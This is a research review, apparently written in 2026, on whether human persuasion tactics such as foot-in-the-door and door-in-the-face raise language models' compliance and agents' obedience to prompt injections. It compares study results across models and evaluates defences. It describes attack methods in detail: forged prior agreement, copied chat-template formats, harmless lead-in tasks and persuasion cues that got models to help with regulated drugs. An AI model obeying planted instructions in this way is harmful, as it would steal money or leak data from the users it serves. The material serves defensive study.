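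In Jordan's version, the user first asked the model to rank every institution of a given kind, present the ranking as objective fact and insult anyone who disagreed. The user then made the smaller target request, which was for a single opinion. In another condition, the target request followed a refused request about a different topic, to test whether any refusal would have the same effect.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing something unrelated | After refusing a larger version |
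|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

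The unrelated refusals come from a second run, in which the rates for direct requests differed from these by about two points at most.

The technique raised compliance on four Anthropic models, by 13.7 to 36.5 points. It lowered compliance on GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, by 15.5 to 23.0 points, and made no clear difference on the other two models. The questions can't explain the split, since 29 of the 60 made Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant.

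All nine models complied more after refusing a request on the same topic than after refusing an unrelated one, although the difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than a point. Asking for less than before therefore seems to increase compliance. The act of refusing also seems to affect models differently. Refusing an unrelated request raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, lowered it on five models and had little effect on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

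The table also shows that five of the nine models complied less often after answering a harmless question than after refusing an unrelated request. GPT-5 mini, for example, complied 11.5% of the time after answering and 33.0% of the time after refusing. This counts against the idea that complying once makes a model more likely to comply again. However, the two conditions also differed in topic, because the harmless question shared a topic with the target request and the refused request didn't. Jordan didn't test a harmless question on a different topic.

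The large gain on Opus 5 also needs careful interpretation, because the model refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of conversations. In some of the others, it gave part or all of the ranking. After doing so, it granted the smaller request at least 97% of the time, as might be expected given that it had already supplied much of the answer. When Jordan kept only the conversations with a real refusal, the gain was still 27 to 34 points, depending on how the questions were weighted.

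None of the gains carried over to requests from the public tests. The door-in-the-face technique produced no significant increase in compliance with those requests on any model. Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often than when asked directly, though with only 30 requests that drop could be chance. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 points on the five models with enough requests to compare. The request itself mattered far more than what came before it. When Jordan tested versions of 265 of these requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of usable content, the models never refused 263 of them in four attempts.

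Other work that Jordan cites also suggests that refusals tend to persist. Singhania and colleagues found in 2025 that attack success in multi-turn conversations fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. That drop probably overstates the effect, because models are more likely to refuse at the start when the request is blatant. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by inserting invented refusals before harmful requests, the reverse of forged agreement, and this also reduced attack success. A model that refuses an attacker's first planted instruction may therefore be more likely to refuse the next one, but nobody seems to have tested this on tool outputs.

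### Clean tool outputs before the harmful one

An agent usually reads several clean tool outputs before it meets a planted instruction, if it meets one at all. In Rashidi's runs on GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 60% at the first output to 10% at the third, but many agents had finished their task before they reached the later outputs. The success rate is therefore the product of two shares:

attack success rate = share of runs that reach the instruction × share of those runs that obey it

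| Position of the instruction | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that obeyed it | Share obeying among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second output | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third output | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth output | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth output | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If agents that reached the third output had obeyed as often as those that reached the first, the success rate at the third output would have been about 23%. Agents that never reached the third output therefore account for about 37 points of the 50-point drop, and lower obedience among those that did accounts for the other 13.

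Even those 13 points are uncertain. With samples this small, a gap as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would arise by chance about one time in six. Rashidi also used the number of tools each agent called to estimate which agents had reached the instruction. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had opened that tool out of order, so it hadn't read two clean outputs first. Excluding that run leaves 1 success in 6.

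Rashidi suggests that clean outputs build a coherent picture of the task, which makes an injected instruction look irrelevant. He calls this context saturation and treats it as a hypothesis, because the runs that reach later outputs aren't a random sample. They tend to involve longer tasks and perhaps more persistent agents. He also mentions the instruction's distance from the point where the model writes its reply, but this seems a poor explanation because the instruction is always in the newest output when the agent first reads it.

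The four file-handling tasks offer a partial check because they usually need at least two tool calls. The attack succeeded twice at the first position, three times at the second and once at the third. In two of the four tasks, the agent ignored the instruction when it was in the first output but obeyed it when it was in the second. One clean output evidently didn't make the agent reliably more careful, though four tasks are too few to show much either way.

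Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the instructions at any position. We can't infer anything from this about the effect of clean outputs, because the injections' success rate couldn't fall below zero. The result is also weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the model called no tools in nine of the 20 runs at the first position. A model that obeyed one instruction in five would still ignore the instructions in all 11 remaining runs about one time in 12.

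The wording of the instruction may matter as much as its position. When the instruction was in the first output, success on GPT-4o-mini ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role. That 50-point difference is as large as the drop in success from the first output to the third. A fair test of clean outputs would keep the task and wording fixed and make every agent read zero, one or two clean outputs before the planted instruction. Rashidi proposes a similar test that pads the context with neutral outputs.

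### Clean conversation before a planted instruction

The *TopicAttack* experiments include a larger test of clean earlier material, though in chatbots instead of agents. In the main tests, the user's question opened the conversation. In a further set, it followed four attack-free questions and answers about the page's subject, all written by GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether their attack would still work in a longer conversation, but comparing the two sets also shows what the clean history changed. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the history, then with it.

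| Chatbot and defence | Plain instruction | Forged completion | Full conversation and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 53.6% → 26.6% | 84.7% → 82.8% | 87.9% → 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 64.4% → 51.3% | 85.8% → 84.0% | 96.4% → 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1, none | 28.6% → 27.6% | 63.4% → 73.6% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, user's request repeated | 19.7% → 9.2% | 25.9% → 21.1% | 79.8% → 71.1% |
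| Llama 3.1 8B, user's request repeated | 27.7% → 19.1% | 30.9% → 18.3% | 79.7% → 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1, user's request repeated | 9.9% → 6.0% | 9.8% → 6.8% | 61.9% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 3.3% → 1.3% | 3.3% → 8.4% | 98.7% → 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, StruQ | 0.1% → 0.2% | 46.2% → 74.7% | 98.2% → 97.7% |

Without a defence, clean history halved the success rate of a plain instruction on Llama 3 8B and reduced it somewhat on Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-4.1 the rate changed by one point over 900 questions, which is well within chance. The full attack's success rate hardly changed on any of the three models. A plain instruction has to compete with whatever the model is already doing, but the full attack includes its own invented conversation, which may be why a real one before it matters so little.

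The effect also depends on the defence. When the developer repeated the user's request after the page, clean history lowered the attacks' success rate in all 18 comparisons, which covered six attacks on three models. With StruQ, clean history raised it in 10 of 12 comparisons. Perhaps a repeated request is more effective when several earlier answers have established what the user wants. StruQ's training may not have prepared a model for long conversations. Chen and colleagues don't test either idea.

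The history contained harmless questions that the chatbot appeared to have answered, so the setup loosely resembles foot-in-the-door. If answering harmless questions generally made models easier to direct, all the attacks should have become more effective. But the questions came from the user and the harmful instruction came from the page, so a model that had become more likely to help the user might well have been less likely to follow the page's instruction. The tested models also hadn't written the earlier answers.

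### When the first request is a smaller version of the target

A different lead-in can make models more compliant. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help in making regulated drugs. They tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, flattery and shared identity. Across 126,000 conversations, using these principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

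Commitment, the study's version of the foot-in-the-door technique, increased compliance the most, from 47% in the control condition to 83%. The user first asked how to make a related but less restricted substance, then asked about the target substance. Shared identity had the second-largest effect, raising compliance from 23% to 45%, while flattery and returning a favour each added about seven percentage points.

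The experiment was much larger than the others on this question, with 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and condition. The researchers chose substances systematically, from categories in US drug law. But they kept only those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so a small push could change the answer. They also counted partial answers as compliance, including those that named chemicals but left out quantities.

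It isn't clear how much of the commitment gain comes from having granted a smaller request. In the researchers' published example, the control conversation contains only the target request, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a smaller version of the same act from that of any other chemistry question. According to Jordan, the researchers scripted the model's compliance with the first request. If so, the model didn't grant that request itself, and the earlier reply worked like forged agreement. The reply also gave the model an example of a detailed answer to copy.

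Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. Compliance ranged from 19% to 57% across their control conversations, which asked for the same substances without using a persuasion principle, so ordinary differences in wording and context could matter more than the average principle did.

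*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Meincke and Shapiro found compliance dropped sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to make their cues less obvious. A clumsy lead-in could therefore make a model less compliant. Detection probably doesn't explain the drops that Jordan found, because a neutral question about advertising agencies contains no tactic to detect. None of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face conversations mentioned a tactic either, though a model can notice something in its reasoning and leave it out of its reply.

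The success of escalating jailbreaks in chat also fits the commitment result better than the neutral-question result.

### Why the results point in different directions

Jordan's nine models included all three that Meincke and colleagues tested, and both studies used the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. Jordan's paper gives the commitment figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the gain on Haiku 4.5. The other two Haiku figures are approximate because they are derived from the overall averages.

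| Model | Opinion, asked directly | Opinion, after a neutral question | Drug request, asked directly | Drug request, after a smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 65.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | about 82% | about 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 26.2% | 86.1% |

Each model became less compliant in one experiment and more compliant in the other, so models can't be sorted into those that a harmless opening makes more compliant and those it makes more cautious. Jordan counted partial answers as failures, but this difference in scoring seems unlikely to have reversed changes of this size. The more likely causes are the lead-in and the target request, which also differed.

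One explanation is that a model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies. Jordan uses a version of this idea to explain the door-in-the-face results. If a model refuses to produce something, that refusal also covers a request for a smaller amount of the same thing, but a refusal because the model can't know the answer may not cover a request for its opinion.

The idea extends to the other lead-ins. A model that has given a detailed answer about one drug continues the pattern by giving a detailed answer about another, while a model that has given a plain factual answer about advertising agencies would break the pattern by offering an unsupported opinion. An agent that has read two clean files and worked on the user's task would continue its pattern by ignoring an instruction in the third. The unrelated harmless task that made Nakash and colleagues' agents more likely to obey also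 fits, provided the pattern is following instructions from that page rather than doing sums.

On this account, earlier material helps an attacker when obeying the harmful instruction looks like continuing what the model was already doing, and whether that material is harmless matters little. The source of the earlier requests matters for the same reason. Following a web page's harmless request gives an agent practice in obeying the page, which it doesn't get from serving the user's harmless requests.

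The account is plausible, but it was proposed after the results, and some of them fit it badly. It doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 more willing to give an opinion, or why clean history made a forged completion more effective against StruQ. It also predicts that a neutral question will make models less likely to produce usable content, yet Jordan found almost no change. It is also flexible, because someone who already knows the result can usually find a pattern that the model was continuing.

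A proper test would keep the harmful instruction and its place in the tool output the same, and vary only what the agent had done before. The agent would first carry out a harmless request, which would come from the user, from the page that later contains the harmful instruction, or from an unrelated page. A control condition would replace the request with a neutral passage of equal length. If the source matters as the account predicts, the attack should succeed most often when the harmless request and the harmful instruction come from the same page, and a request from the user should help the attack least or even hinder it. If the harmless request raised the success rate equally whatever its source, that would be general compliance, which is closer to what the foot-in-the-door effect would suggest.

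## Where does the comparison with people fail, and what survives?

The source of a harmless request can matter only if the model keeps track of who wrote what. People do this so easily that theories of the foot-in-the-door effect can take it for granted. The human experiments rest on several similar assumptions, each of which can fail when a request arrives in a tool output.

### Knowing who is asking

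A model can do something close to mistaking someone else's words for its own thoughts, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* has some of the best evidence of how this happens. A woman who signs a petition on her doorstep knows that the volunteer is asking and that the signature is hers. A fraudster might mislead her about who he is, but she won't mistake his words for her own thoughts.

The researchers put each passage of ordinary web text under five role labels: system (the label for standing instructions), user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only what the labels do inside the model. In a conversation about gardening, the style of the text evidently outweighed the label. The probe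 gave passages of reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the original labels, 83% after the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% after they labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

The same thing happened with tool outputs. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, text that sounded like a user's message scored 76 to 88% as user text even when it was labeled as tool output.

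To test whether this affects behaviour, the researchers hid one command in web pages, surrounded by 212 framings that varied what the page claimed about its source. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text. The command never changed, so its content can't explain the difference. Some other feature of a framing could have raised both the probe's score and how often the agent obeyed, but the score still predicted obedience among framings that all claimed to come from the user.

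In another experiment, forged reasoning in a chat message succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers rephrased it to change its style but keep the argument. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones. This is hard to explain as persuasion, since people usually have to find a bad argument at least somewhat convincing to accept it.

The best reply is that models do distinguish their own writing from other text to some extent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each made more confident predictions when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a model that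 had not yet been trained as an assistant, which suggests that assistant training produces it.

These findings are compatible because a model can respond differently to unfamiliar text without treating it as someone else's writing. G. and Lindsey compared answers that nobody had written to deceive the reader. In the role experiments, forged reasoning scored higher as reasoning (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%).

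### Agreement that nobody gave

In the human experiments, people must themselves grant the first request, or at least try to. An attacker can skip this step by forging agreement. The planted conversations that Chang and colleagues tested all end with an invented assistant agreeing to the harmful instruction, and the commitment experiment by Meincke and colleagues also seems to have used a scripted first reply.

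But people can also be wrong about what they agreed to. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot replies. On four trials each, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked for their reasons. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of the reply they had turned down. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote. This is compatible with self-perception theory, because people can draw conclusions from behaviour they wrongly believe was theirs.

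Models did better than people on a similar test. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the other reply. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. However, the models' real answers were still in the context, whereas the people had no record to check. When Wu removed the reasons from the first answer and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false statement.

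Forged agreement in a tool output usually concerns something the model has never discussed, so no real answer contradicts it. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models sometimes recognise replies they didn't write, and often return to their usual answer without mentioning it.

People and models can therefore both be misled about their own past, and the difference is mainly in how much effort it takes. Deceiving people this way requires careful staging for each person, while a few lines of text can be enough to mislead a model.

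### Seeing both requests at once

Freedman and Fraser's participants knew nothing about the household inventory when they answered questions about soap, but an agent that opens a page with two planted instructions reads both before acting. This difference weakens the comparison most for the paired arrangement, because the harmless task still produced more than half of its usual gain when Nakash and colleagues put it last.

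Reading a request also doesn't commit a model to it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run had the same context at that point, so no particular choice existed yet, and the model's later answers were spread across the ten options. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the context, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. After a model had stated its own choice, its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

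A person can decide something without saying or writing it, but in this experiment the model had no commitment until it was recorded in text. In the paired arrangement, the agent's first written thought may already include both requests. If so, the agent never accepts the small request before considering the large one.

This objection is much weaker when the instructions come in separate tool outputs. Xu and colleagues' agents had carried out several helpful steps before they saw the harmful one, as theories of the human effect require. In one respect, those theories fit such an agent better than a person. Doliński objected that people grant and refuse dozens of other requests between the two that researchers study, any of which could change how they see themselves. An agent's earlier actions stay in its context word for word, at least until the context fills up and the program shortens it.

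### Asking for something harmful

Experiments on people mostly end with a request that serves a good cause, and the wider research on moral behaviour found no general slide from one bad act to the next. But harmless lead-ins helped attackers get agents to transfer money or leak data, and the models Meincke and colleagues tested gave more help with a regulated drug after a reply about a less restricted substance. Neither result should have occurred if the effect needed a good cause. A good cause is also one of the conditions for the door-in-the-face technique in people, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports no sign of that condition in the models' refusals.

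The best defence of the comparison is that "harmful" has two meanings here. Explaining how to make a regulated drug is harmful whoever asks. Other actions, such as transferring money or changing who can see a code repository (both examples from Nakash and colleagues), are routine when the user wants them done and harmful when an outsider does. An agent that mistakes the outsider's instruction for the user's may be doing what looks like an ordinary favour, like the adults who bought a magazine for a 12-year-old boy in a French bookshop.

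For most planted instructions, the problem of harm largely reduces to the problem of source. This defence of the comparison doesn't cover the drug requests, where models went further than people have been shown to go in experiments.

### Starting afresh

After people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened only for choices that people correctly remembered, both in healthy participants and in patients with amnesia. If a first request works in a similar way, it should have no effect on a model that keeps no record of it. An attacker therefore has to fit the whole sequence of requests into a single session if the model has no stored memory.

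The lack of memory also helps the attacker, because a failed attempt leaves no suspicion behind. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 0.5% of the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts, and a 90% chance in 460. Real attempts aren't fully independent. Liu and colleagues' attack on browsing agents worked on about two thirds of tasks at the first attempt. Independent attempts would have raised that to 96% within three attempts, but Liu and colleagues measured 92%, presumably because some tasks were consistently harder to attack. But attackers can also learn from their failures. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites research in which people and programs that kept adapting their attacks came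 close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

In defense of the comparison, fraudsters also make many attempts, by sending one email to a million people, but they can't send it to the same person a million times and have her forget it each time. An attacker who plants text in a web page faces limits too, since the agent may visit only once and the attacker may never see what the agent did.

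Giving agents a stored memory would narrow this difference. An agent could remember that a site had tried to misuse it. But Liu and colleagues say attackers can hide text in stored memory, among other places, and memory would also let a first request affect what the agent does days later.

### Large effects and reversed ones

The foot-in-the-door effect is small on average in people, with an r of about .09 to .17, but in models an opening message can more than double the success rate of the request that follows or cut it sharply. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle that Meincke and colleagues tested, significantly in 19 of them. But in Jordan's tests, a harmless opening question made all nine models less likely to comply with opinion requests. The door-in-the-face technique raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Jordan concludes that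 techniques for influencing people carry over to models "one model family at a time".

People vary too, as Guadagno and colleagues' students did, so a small average could hide large effects in both directions.

The two kinds of average also measure different things, because running one model 500 times is closer to testing one person 500 times, with no memory between trials, than to testing 500 people. On that view, Jordan's nine models count as nine participants, and the four models that Nakash and colleagues tested count as four. It would not be surprising if four people all responded strongly to a tactic whose average effect is small, especially if the researchers had picked requests where a little pressure could change the answer, as Meincke and colleagues did.

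So the size of an effect in models can't be compared directly with its size in people. The reversals are a bigger problem for predictions based on the human findings, because those findings don't indicate in which direction a given model will respond.

### Four explanations for the same result

If a harmless lead-in doesn't affect a model the way it affects a person, something else must explain why it often helps an attack. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, and they make different predictions.

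| Explanation | How the lead-in helps | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Source confusion | It makes planted text look like the user's or the model's own | Imitating a trusted source should matter more than what the lead-in asks for |
| Pattern continuation | It adds text that the model then continues in the same vein | The same text should work equally well whoever wrote it |
| From thought to action | It gets both requests into the agent's plan | It should add nothing once the harmful action is in the plan |
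| Consistency with an earlier turn | The model has already answered or acted in a certain way | The model's own reply should have more influence than the same reply from someone else |

Source confusion is the best explanation for forged agreement and copied chat formats. It also helps explain why models differ. In Chang and colleagues' InjecAgent tests, putting the harmful instruction in the model's own chat format raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 57.3% on GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on Grok-2. The researchers point out that Grok-2's format separates the roles only lightly, so copying it may add little authority. That can't be the full reason, because copying the format raised the success rate on Grok-2 by 13 points on the other benchmark.

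Source confusion less clearly explains why attacks succeed more often when a harmless request comes first. A request to add two numbers, halfway down a bug report, doesn't obviously sound more like the user than a request to transfer money does. Researchers could settle this by using role probes to measure how much the harmful instruction looks like user text with and without the harmless request before it. If the harmless request raised the success rate without changing the probe score, source confusion couldn't be the reason.

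The explanation based on thought and action fits the results for GPT-4o-mini better than those for the two Llama models. It also does not cover chat, where a smaller request can raise compliance even though no tool call follows.

The remaining two explanations are hard to separate because a model's earlier reply is both something it wrote and part of the text it continues. The most direct attempts to separate them are experiments that test whether models adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, as people do.

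### Essays, free choice and a model's own answers

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the standard test for cognitive dissonance. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on an unrelated topic as a control. It then rated him on four questions, after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued.

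Lehr and colleagues saw that this could be what they call a context window effect, where more positive text is a likely continuation of a positive essay. In a second experiment, with 900 runs, they varied whether the model seemed to have a choice. In some runs they ordered it to write one kind of essay, and in others they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Dissonance theory predicts that people's opinions change more after a free choice, while a context window effect gives no reason to expect a larger change.

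| Essay | Shift when ordered to write it (d) | Shift when given a nominal choice (d) |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Here d is the difference from the control group divided by the typical spread of scores. It is misleading to compare these values with results from people, as Lehr and colleagues do when they call the effects enormous by human standards. In an experiment on people, the spread includes real differences of opinion between them. Here every score came from one model, so the spread was small and even a modest shift would give a large d. The difference between the two columns is more interesting. It held up when another model rated the essays and the researchers adjusted for their quality, so better essays don't seem to explain it.

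In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment three times, and in some runs had the user supply the essay instead of asking the model to write it. The ratings still moved in the essay's direction. They argue that everything in the context affects a model's output, regardless of who wrote it, so the result can be explained without dissonance or anything like a self.

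This is strong evidence that the model doesn't have to write the essay for its ratings to change. It is weaker evidence that authorship adds nothing, because an effect can appear in both conditions and still be larger in one. Cummins and colleagues also didn't vary whether the model was offered a choice, and the effect of that offer was the main evidence against simple continuation. They respond that small changes in wording often have large and arbitrary effects on models. That may well be right, and researchers could check by writing 20 versions each of the order and the offer. If the offers still produced larger shifts, quirks of wording would be an unlikely cause.

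Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they present new data against the critics' experiment. Even if they are right about the model, the human side of the comparison is uncertain, because a multilab replication has cast doubt on whether this procedure gives robust evidence of dissonance in people.

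Better evidence for consistency comes from a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it supporting, opposing or no advice and asked for a final answer, with its first answer either shown or hidden. Averaged across the three advice conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

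Simple copying might produce this result, so the researchers tried an easier task, picking the even number out of two. They sometimes replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its original answer, so its answers still depended on the question. The model's tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from another model. Copying alone wouldn't explain that, because the answer itself was the same.

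Cummins and colleagues found that an essay shifts a model's ratings regardless of who wrote it, while Kumaran and colleagues found that the supposed author of an answer matters a great deal. Both findings may hold because an essay contains arguments and a tone that can affect later text. A bare choice between two latitudes has neither, so its influence depends on whose choice it was. If so, pattern continuation should matter most when the lead-in resembles the target, as in the drug requests, and consistency should matter most when the model has taken a position of its own.

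Neither experiment involved a harmful instruction. Kumaran and colleagues also found that when the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified. This tendency works against consistency. An agent may stick to what it has already written and still give too much weight to new text that contradicts it.

The most likely explanation for the paired attack seems to be a combination of pattern continuation and the agent's tendency to carry out what it has written in its thoughts. Both allow a harmless task to help even when it comes last, since a page with two instructions can prompt a two-step plan in either order. Consistency with an earlier turn can't explain the gain in that case, but it remains a good candidate explanation when an agent has actually completed a site's earlier steps.

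### The case for calling models "parahuman"

Meincke and colleagues use "parahuman" to describe how models respond to social persuasion much as people do. They don't claim that models have experiences or understand what is happening. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they consider training the most plausible explanation. On their account, human writing contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and following through on commitments, and a model that learns to predict such text learns those sequences too. Further training also rewards replies that human raters find polite and cooperative.

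This reading survives much of the criticism above, because a regularity can be useful for prediction even if its causes in people and in models are entirely different. Nakash and colleagues took their hypothesis from Freedman and Fraser, tested it on agents and found a large effect. Someone who rejected ideas from psychology because a model has no self-image to change might never have run the experiment. Cummins and colleagues object that every effect in a model works through its context, but they leave open which contexts have which effects, and psychology at least offers a list of candidates.

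The comparison with people has been much better at suggesting experiments than at predicting when an effect will grow, shrink or reverse, which a useful analogy should also do. The human study closest to the paired attack, by Chartrand and colleagues, would have led Nakash and colleagues to expect the opposite of what they found. They predicted correctly because they relied on the general foot-in-the-door finding instead of the study that best matched their design.

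The training account also doesn't easily explain why models differ. Developers train their models on broadly similar collections of human writing, so if that writing were the main cause, the models should mostly respond in the same direction. But in Jordan's door-in-the-face results, the responses split largely by developer and model family. Later training, which varies more between developers, may therefore matter more than the human text.

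Meincke and colleagues call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". That is fair for the requests they tested in chat, because their prompts needed no special knowledge of how models work, but it doesn't extend to tool outputs. Copying a model's chat format, which has no equivalent in human persuasion, raised attack success much more than adding a persuasive conversation did.

### How the human predictions fare in models

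The theories of the human effect made several predictions that don't depend on what a model is. Some of them hold.

| Prediction from people | What happens in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first request must come first | Placing it first helps, but a harmless task also works when it comes last | Mostly fails |
| Carrying out the first request matters | A harmless task helps much more when the agent has the tool for it | Holds, perhaps for another reason |
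| The first act must seem freely chosen | A nominal choice increased the shift in GPT-4o's ratings | Untested for planted requests |
| Related requests work better | A smaller version of a drug request helped, but so did unrelated sums, and a neutral question on the same topic lowered compliance | Fails as a general rule |
| Refusing the first request backfires | An unrelated refusal lowered compliance with opinion requests on five of nine models and raised it on two | Depends on the model |
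| A quick second request from the same source can backfire | It didn't in the paired attack, but compliance fell in chat after a harmless question | Fails for tool outputs so far |
| The target should serve a good cause | Lead-ins helped with theft, data leaks and drug requests | Fails |

The prediction about carrying out the first request has the best support. The comparison is less secure, though, because the success rates exclude invalid runs, including those in which an agent called a missing tool. The reason for the effect may also differ from the one in people, since a completed tool call can make the next instruction look like the next step of the same job.

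The conclusion about related requests depends on what "related" means. For models, whether the first request and the target request share a subject may matter less than whether they call for the same kind of response, as the two drug requests did.

The prediction about free choice would be the most informative to test, because it separates self-perception from the simpler explanations. An experiment could present a harmless request in a tool output as optional in one condition and required in another, then follow both with the same harmful instruction. People who feel they had no choice learn little about themselves from complying, so the optional version should make people more likely to grant the target request. An agent that was only continuing a pattern of obedience would respond at least as strongly to the required version.

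## Which defences follow from the comparison, and which from its failure?

If an agent follows a harmful instruction because it has already agreed to something small, the obvious defence is to make it stop and reconsider. If it obeys web pages because it can't reliably tell instructions from data, a better defence would track where each piece of text came from, or limit what the agent can do after reading text from outsiders. In the experiments so far, asking an agent to reconsider had almost no effect. Having a second model judge the agent's plans worked well but blocked many harmless ones. Training a model to rank its sources helps mainly against attacks that resemble its training examples. Firm limits on actions work however gradually an attacker leads up to an instruction, but they prevent only the harms that their designers anticipated.

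### Making the agent reconsider

Nakash and colleagues found that agents usually carry out whatever they have written in their thoughts, so they put their checks between the thought and the action. For self-reflection, they added an instruction to the agent's prompt to reassess the safety of its plan after each thought. For the hesitation check, another model, Llama-3.1-70B, read the thought and looked for signs of reluctance. A broader safety check tested whether it was safe and appropriate for the agent to continue.

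The researchers tested the checks against their strongest attack, in which a sum comes before the harmful instruction. To count false alarms, they also ran the checks on 1,000 harmless thoughts that GPT-4o had written.

| Check | GPT-4o-mini | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mean | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 81.8% | |
| Self-reflection | 63.6% | 74.5% | 89.2% | 93.9% | 80.3% | 0% |
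| Hesitation | 62.0% | 67.4% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 69.8% | 0% |
| Safety | 2.0% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 16% |

Self-reflection was no more effective against the harmful instruction alone, where it lowered average success from 41.9% to 37.6%. Part of that drop may come from counting only valid runs. On Llama-3.1, self-reflection cut success among valid runs from 70.5% to 62.8% but raised the share of valid runs from 51.2% to 83.3%. The attack therefore succeeded in about 52% of all runs with self-reflection, compared with 36% without it.

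The hesitation check can work only if the agent expresses some doubt, and most of these agents evidently didn't. It did best on Llama-3, where it stopped nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The safety check was far more effective, but it seems to work by detecting harmful plans in general, not by undoing a first agreement. It reduced average success by 92% when the harmless task was present and by 91% when it wasn't. If it worked by undoing a first agreement, it should have helped more when the harmless task was present. A general detector is useful whether or not the foot-in-the-door effect contributes to the attack.

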